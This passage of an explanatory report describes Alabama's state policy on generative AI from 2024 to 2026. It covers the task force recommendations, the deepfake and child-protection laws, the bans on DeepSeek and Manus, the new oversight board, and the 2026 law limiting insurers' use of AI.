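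10. keep the task force's website current, with lists of training resources and Alabama GenAI companies.

These vary a good deal in substance, and the accountability framework gets only one sentence. The task force also expected data classification to reduce hallucinations, which is doubtful because sorting records by sensitivity helps keep private information out of the wrong system but does little to stop a model from inventing facts.

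The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards, offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If Alabama's Medicaid agency wanted a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility, it would govern the system by deciding who approves it and who answers for its mistakes. To map the risks, staff would identify what could go wrong, such as the chatbot telling an eligible family that it does not qualify. They would then measure how often this happens and whether their safeguards help. To manage the risks, they would fix or restrict the chatbot, monitor it in use and plan for failures. The agency would repeat the cycle for as long as it ran the system.

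OIT had already aligned the state's technology policies with NIST's security frameworks in April 2024, so this was a natural next step. But the AI framework does not set error limits for agencies, such as how many wrong answers about Medicaid are too many, so Alabama would have to set them itself.

The task force recommended agency policies instead of specific state laws on government use of GenAI, because the technology was still changing and policies are easier to revise. Agencies would adopt a policy before using GenAI, define their terms, audit who has access and set procedures for human oversight. At the October meeting, Willie Fields of OIT said some uses "definitely need some human oversight". Alabama Daily News' *Alabama AI Task Force to recommend tight guardrails for government use* gave an example of the danger from Alaska, where the education commissioner had used GenAI to draft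 a school cellphone policy that was full of errors.

Urquhart had argued against strict legislation in July, calling a new Colorado law "very punitive" and saying, "We don’t want to put ourselves in a box." Representative Mike Shaw, a Republican member of the task force, welcomed the absence of proposed laws. He said some states had passed "huge laws" that would hurt their competitiveness, according to Alabama Daily News' *Alabama task force embraces generative AI in final report*.

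The case for flexibility is reasonable for internal rules on a new technology. Shaw's point about competitiveness is weaker, because it concerns laws that burden businesses, while the recommendation covers only the state's own use of AI. Flexibility also lets an agency head weaken a policy as quickly as improve it, and it gives the public less to rely on than a statute would.

The proposed oversight board would supervise how agencies develop, deploy and monitor GenAI, compile a list of approved tools, and check that agencies used secure platforms and kept backups and logs. Mike Owens, presenting for the policy group in September, wanted the board to combine expertise in security, systems administration and software development. Fields said at the same meeting that agency heads were ultimately responsible for what their GenAI systems produced but needed help deciding whether to authorize one,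 according to the Alabama Reflector story that Rocket City Now carried. The task force did not specify whether the board could stop agencies from using unapproved tools. The state later set up the board under a 2025 act, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Gov. Ivey establishes board to oversee emerging technology* (2026).

Vendors would fill out a questionnaire about their GenAI systems, focused on how they had trained and secured the model, and the oversight board would review the answers. Before signing a contract, vendors would attest that they met the security requirements in the NIST framework and any others the state added. The guidelines would cover GenAI inside products the state had already bought, the main gap in the inventory.

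This is probably the most useful of the ten recommendations, because a vendor is better placed than a state employee to know what is in its software. But an attestation made before signing would not cover contracts already in force. And because the NIST framework is guidance on managing risk, not a list of security tests, a promise to meet it would mean little until Alabama wrote specific requirements.

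The task force submitted its report on November 30, 2024, and Ivey released it on March 25, 2025. Coverage in Alabama Daily News and in Government Technology's *Alabama GenAI Task Force Maps Out Its Responsible Use* quoted only Ivey and task force members and included no outside criticism. In the Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Governor Ivey Releases GenAI Task Force Final Report*, Ivey said Alabama would continue to be a leader "especially in the ethical use of artificial intelligence". She did not say which recommendations she would adopt.

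## Bans, an oversight board and AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In spring 2024, as the task force began its meetings, Alabama's legislature passed three criminal laws on deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made or altered with AI. Ivey signed all three. Unlike Executive Order 738, which directed only executive-branch agencies, these laws apply to everyone in the state.

### Deepfakes and facial recognition

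Representative Prince Chestnut, a Democrat, was the lead sponsor of Alabama's law on AI-made media in elections. The Alabama Legislature's *HB172* (2024) makes it a crime to distribute an AI-made image, recording or video in the 90 days before an election if it falsely shows someone saying or doing something and a reasonable person would believe it. Prosecutors must also prove that the distributor knew it was false and meant to harm a candidate and change votes by fooling people. A first offense is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail. A second conviction within five years is a felony.

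A disclaimer makes the same material legal. It must stay on screen throughout a video or be spoken at the beginning and end of an audio clip. The law does not cover fakes posted more than 90 days before the vote or those made with ordinary editing software.

The law's parody exemption covers only satire that depends on a performer's ability to impersonate a candidate, "and not upon technology or artificial intelligence", so a parody made with AI needs either a disclaimer or an audience that recognizes it as parody. Lawyers for Christopher Kohls, who makes AI-generated videos mocking politicians, asked the state about this in October 2024. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2024) replied that Kohls's videos "would fall well outside" the law and promised not to let prosecutions proceed against people who were simply exercising their free speech rights. Attorney General Steve Marshall also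 stressed that every element of the offense must be proven, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *AG* (2024).

That promise covers only prosecutions. The law also lets a candidate, a person shown in the video or a group representing voters ask a court for a permanent order against the distributor. Courts can dismiss frivolous suits, and the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the distributor knew the video was false, but a satirist could still have to hire a lawyer.

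The legislature passed the bill without a dissenting vote, Government Technology reported. Ivey signed it, which is her only known role in the law. It took effect on October 1, 2024, five weeks before the presidential election.

Ivey had signed HB 161 on April 24. The law made it a crime to knowingly create, record or alter a private image without the consent of the person shown, if that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to prohibit nonconsensual creation or alteration of private images* (2024). Representative Moore, who presented the bill, described a case in which someone photographed a female colleague without her consent and used the pictures to generate sexual material, Alabama Daily News reported. The code section that HB 161 amended already made distributing such images a misdemeanor for a first offense and a felony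 after that.

Ivey was more visibly involved in the third law, on child sexual abuse material. The idea came from two Republican legislators, Representative Matt Woods and Senator April Weaver, who wrote the bill after two boys at Demopolis Middle School allegedly put the faces of six female students onto pornographic images. Koplowitz (2024) reported that when Ivey signed it on April 30, she connected it to her State of the State speech and said it would protect children from "the potential dangers of AI".

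The *Alabama Child Protection Act of 2024* extends the existing crimes to any image that a reasonable person would take for a real child, however it was made. It also raises the age limit from 17 to 18. Possession is a Class C felony, distribution a Class B felony and production a Class A felony, which carries at least ten years in prison. Victims can sue, and local school boards must adopt policies on the subject.

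The act's main practical effect is that prosecutors no longer have to prove that the child in an image exists. The legislature complained in the act's opening findings that defendants often insist that the state show their images are not computer-generated. A defendant can still avoid conviction by showing that the person was a real adult.

This may also make the law vulnerable in court. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors, partly because making them involved no real child. Alabama's earlier law covered only obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect, but the 2024 act removed that requirement. The state has a good argument in cases like the one in Demopolis, where the faces belonged to real girls. Its argument is weaker if an image depicts no real child,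 though the act's limit to images that look real may help.

Ivey had also signed an earlier limit on AI in policing on April 6, 2022, according to Plural's *SB 56* (2022). The Alabama Legislature's *SB56* (2022), sponsored by Senator Arthur Orr, bars police from arresting someone or establishing probable cause solely because facial recognition software matched the person's face to a database. Police need other lawfully obtained evidence, but the law does not say how much, and it sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it.

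### The bans on TikTok, DeepSeek and Manus

On March 26, 2025, the day after she released the task force's report, Ivey banned two Chinese AI products, DeepSeek and Manus, from state networks and devices. DeepSeek offers a chatbot and publishes the models behind it for anyone to download. Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Her model was her December 12, 2022, ban on the video app TikTok, a decision she called a "no brainer". In the memorandum, which Quad Cities Daily's *Governor Ivey Bans TikTok On State Devices And Networks* (2022) printed in full, Ivey wrote that TikTok collected far more data than a video app needed, including keystroke patterns and location, and that Chinese law could force its parent company to share the data with the Communist Party.

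The Alabama Office of Information Technology (OIT) set the technical rules in *Policy 601* (2022), which required agencies that run their own networks to block TikTok's traffic, keep the app off state phones, monitor attempts to reach it and prove compliance on request. OIT also advised employees to delete TikTok from their personal phones. Ivey's memorandum mentioned exceptions for law enforcement and other essential government work, but Policy 601 specified none.

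The 2025 memorandum reused this arrangement and much of the wording. The Alabama Office of Information Technology lists both documents under titles that begin "Protecting Alabama from Chinese Infiltration". Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems* reports that Ivey said DeepSeek and Manus posed unacceptable risks because of their ties to the Chinese government and "their vast data-collection capabilities", and that she also raised concerns about censorship and propaganda. Calhoun Journal's *Governor Kay Ivey Bans DeepSeek and Manus AI Technologies on State Devices* quotes a separate statement in which she said "Alabama takes no chances" on threats from the Chinese government.

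The argument about data is strongest for DeepSeek's own website and app. Oklahoma banned DeepSeek that month, objecting that the company stored users' chats, files and internet addresses in China, Government Technology reported in *2 More States Ban DeepSeek From State Devices, Citing Risks*. An agency that ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own isolated servers would not send DeepSeek that data. The concern about censorship would remain, because a model's training shapes its answers wherever it runs.

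The memorandum also committed the state more broadly to paying particular attention to software linked to any "foreign country of concern", which the legislature had defined as China (but not Taiwan), Iran, North Korea and Russia. It did not ban all software from those countries. The policy behind the memorandum, the Alabama Office of Information Technology (OIT)'s *Configuration Management Policy* (2025), does not name the four countries. It requires OIT to keep a list of unauthorized software and websites, and the state to review it at least once a year. Exceptions may include police investigations and public safety work.

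A much stricter rule in the same policy requires the state to block all software it has not specifically permitted. If agencies had fully followed that rule, they would not have needed a separate list of forbidden products. The list suggests that, in practice, the Alabama Office of Information Technology (OIT) expected to block known threats one at a time. Its newsletter for state agencies, *OIT Access* (2025), reported that OIT had blocked the sites where it could and advised agencies with their own networks to do the same.

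Ivey presented the ban as consistent with the task force's advice, but none of its ten recommendations called for banning a product. Other states' bans seem more likely to have prompted hers. Texas banned Chinese AI and social media apps from government devices on January 31, 2025 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*, 2025). Virginia followed on February 11 with an executive order against DeepSeek (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). Tennessee banned DeepSeek and Manus on March 6, the day Manus launched, and *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (Office of the Governor of Tennessee, 2025) says it was the first state to ban Manus.

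Alabama acted almost eight weeks after Texas and 20 days after Tennessee. Nebraska, Arkansas and Oklahoma had also acted by then, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). Marshall had already joined other attorneys general earlier in March in urging Congress to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### The Technology Quality Assurance Board

The Alabama Office of Information Technology (OIT) had planned an oversight body for AI before Ivey released the task force's report. In January 2025 Daniel Urquhart, the secretary of information technology, approved OIT's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Policy* (2025), which called for a board of OIT staff and agency technology chiefs. The policy is based on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and agencies that use generative AI must periodically attest that they follow it. The policy also covers AI that makes predictions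 or decisions, so its scope is broader than Executive Order 738's.

The policy directs the state to define how much risk it will tolerate from each type of AI system, but gives no levels. It also requires human intervention in "critical tasks" but does not specify which tasks are critical.

Representative Mike Shaw, who had served on the task force, sponsored the bill that put a board into state law. He called the planned board a "clearinghouse for technology". Most of the bill reorganized OIT and formally gave it responsibility for cybersecurity, which it already handled. According to StateScoop's *Alabama forms emerging tech board, codifies IT office’s cyber responsibilities*, legislators had few questions. One asked whether the bill had anything to do with "our crypto monies", and another wondered aloud whether anyone in the room could understand Shaw. Ivey signed the bill on May 13, 2025,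 as Act 2025-369.

The Alabama Legislature's *HB207* (2025) directs the secretary of information technology, in consultation with the governor, to adopt rules creating a technology quality assurance board for "novel technologies". This is one of 28 powers and duties the act lists for the secretary. The board is to use ethical guidelines, security and privacy controls, and continuing compliance checks. The act does not mention AI, name the board's members, set a deadline for creating the board or provide a penalty for agencies that ignore it.

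Ivey announced the board in early 2026. Its members come from seven agencies: OIT, finance, law enforcement, education, Medicaid, revenue and transportation. Ivey said it would help the state judge new tools "through a lens of cybersecurity, privacy and operational excellence", according to the Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Governor Ivey Forms Technology Quality Assurance Board to Oversee Innovation*. The board is also meant to help carry out the task force's recommendations on the NIST framework, agency policies and employee training.

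The education department has a seat even though the act's definition of a state agency excludes it. The law also leaves out local school boards, public universities, the legislature and the courts, unless they agree to take part. The membership list, like the task force's, includes no consumer or civil liberties group.

The Technology Quality Assurance Board (TQAB) first met in February 2026, about 15 months after the task force recommended creating it. On February 17, it adopted the Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Charter of the Alabama Technology Quality Assurance Board* (2026). Under the charter, the board is to identify new technologies and work with agencies before they acquire or use them. This timing is right because an agency has more leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract.

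The board's power to act on a bad answer is less clear. The act refers to "establishing and enforcing" measures, but the Alabama Office of Information Technology (OIT) describes the TQAB as a "key advisory partner" and says that legal authority over state systems belongs to OIT. The strongest power in the act supports this reading, because no state agency may pay for information technology without OIT's written approval. If the TQAB objected to a chatbot for Medicaid patients, it would have to persuade OIT to refuse the purchase.

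Purchasing controls would also miss free chatbots and AI features that vendors add to existing software, the same gaps that had weakened the task force's inventory.

It is also unclear whether OIT has adopted the formal rules the act calls for, in addition to the charter. This matters because the Alabama Office of Information Technology's *OIT Administrative Rules* invites the public to comment on proposed rules.

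The act creating the board mostly fits with the task force's preference for agency policies over new state laws on the government's use of GenAI. It requires the state to have a board and lists the kinds of safeguards it should use, but leaves their content to rules and policies. A future governor could not abolish the board by executive order but could leave it with little to do, because the act sets no minimum standard for an AI system and does not specify how often the board must meet.

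### Health insurance and federal pressure

In 2026 Alabama limited health insurers' use of AI. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the plan will pay for a treatment. Software can sort these requests quickly, but it can also turn down a patient whose case is unusual. Senator Orr's bill on the subject passed the House 102 to 0 and its final Senate vote 33 to 0, according to LegiScan's *AL SB63* (2026).

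The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), which took effect on October 1, 2026, allows insurers to use AI to approve requests. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change a request on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's AI must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances, and the insurer must disclose that it uses AI and review the results periodically.

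Each year the insurer must also certify that its AI does not discriminate illegally and "does not rely on a group dataset". Read literally, the second condition could rule out most such systems, because developers normally train them on the records of many patients. The legislature probably meant that an insurer should not deny care to one patient merely because of averages for others. The state Department of Insurance, which must write rules to enforce the law, could clarify the condition.

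Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. An insurer can meet the law's requirements by having a company representative attest to compliance, after reasonably relying on internal policies and outside vendors. As written, this applies even to the rule that a health professional must make denials. The law also sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a doctor who approved the software's denials in bulk might technically comply.

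If the department finds a violation after a hearing, it can order the insurer to correct its procedures. For repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, it can fine the insurer up to $5,000, which is trivial for a large company, or suspend or revoke its authority to operate. Revocation is a serious threat, but a regulator would hesitate to use it against an insurer that covers many Alabamians.

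AI Law Wiki's *News Alabama SB 63 Health Insurance AI Signed April 2026* (2026) says that Ivey signed the bill on April 17 and that it also covers claims processing. But the bill's rules on medical decisions concern only prior authorization. There is little sign that Ivey promoted the bill. The Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Governor Ivey Signs Bills to Enhance Alabamians’ Health and Healthcare Delivery* lists nine health measures from the 2026 session and omits SB 63. The omission is weak evidence, though, because her office seems to have published the list before the bill became law.

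SB 63 became law while the federal government was trying to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it, 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged too burdensome. Alabama's allocation from the broadband program was about $1.4 billion, but only funds not needed to build networks were at risk.

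The order also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety and for state governments' own purchases and use of AI. Alabama's child protection act and the TQAB fit those exceptions. SB 63 and the election law do not clearly fit either, so they would be more likely to be overridden if Congress passed such a law.
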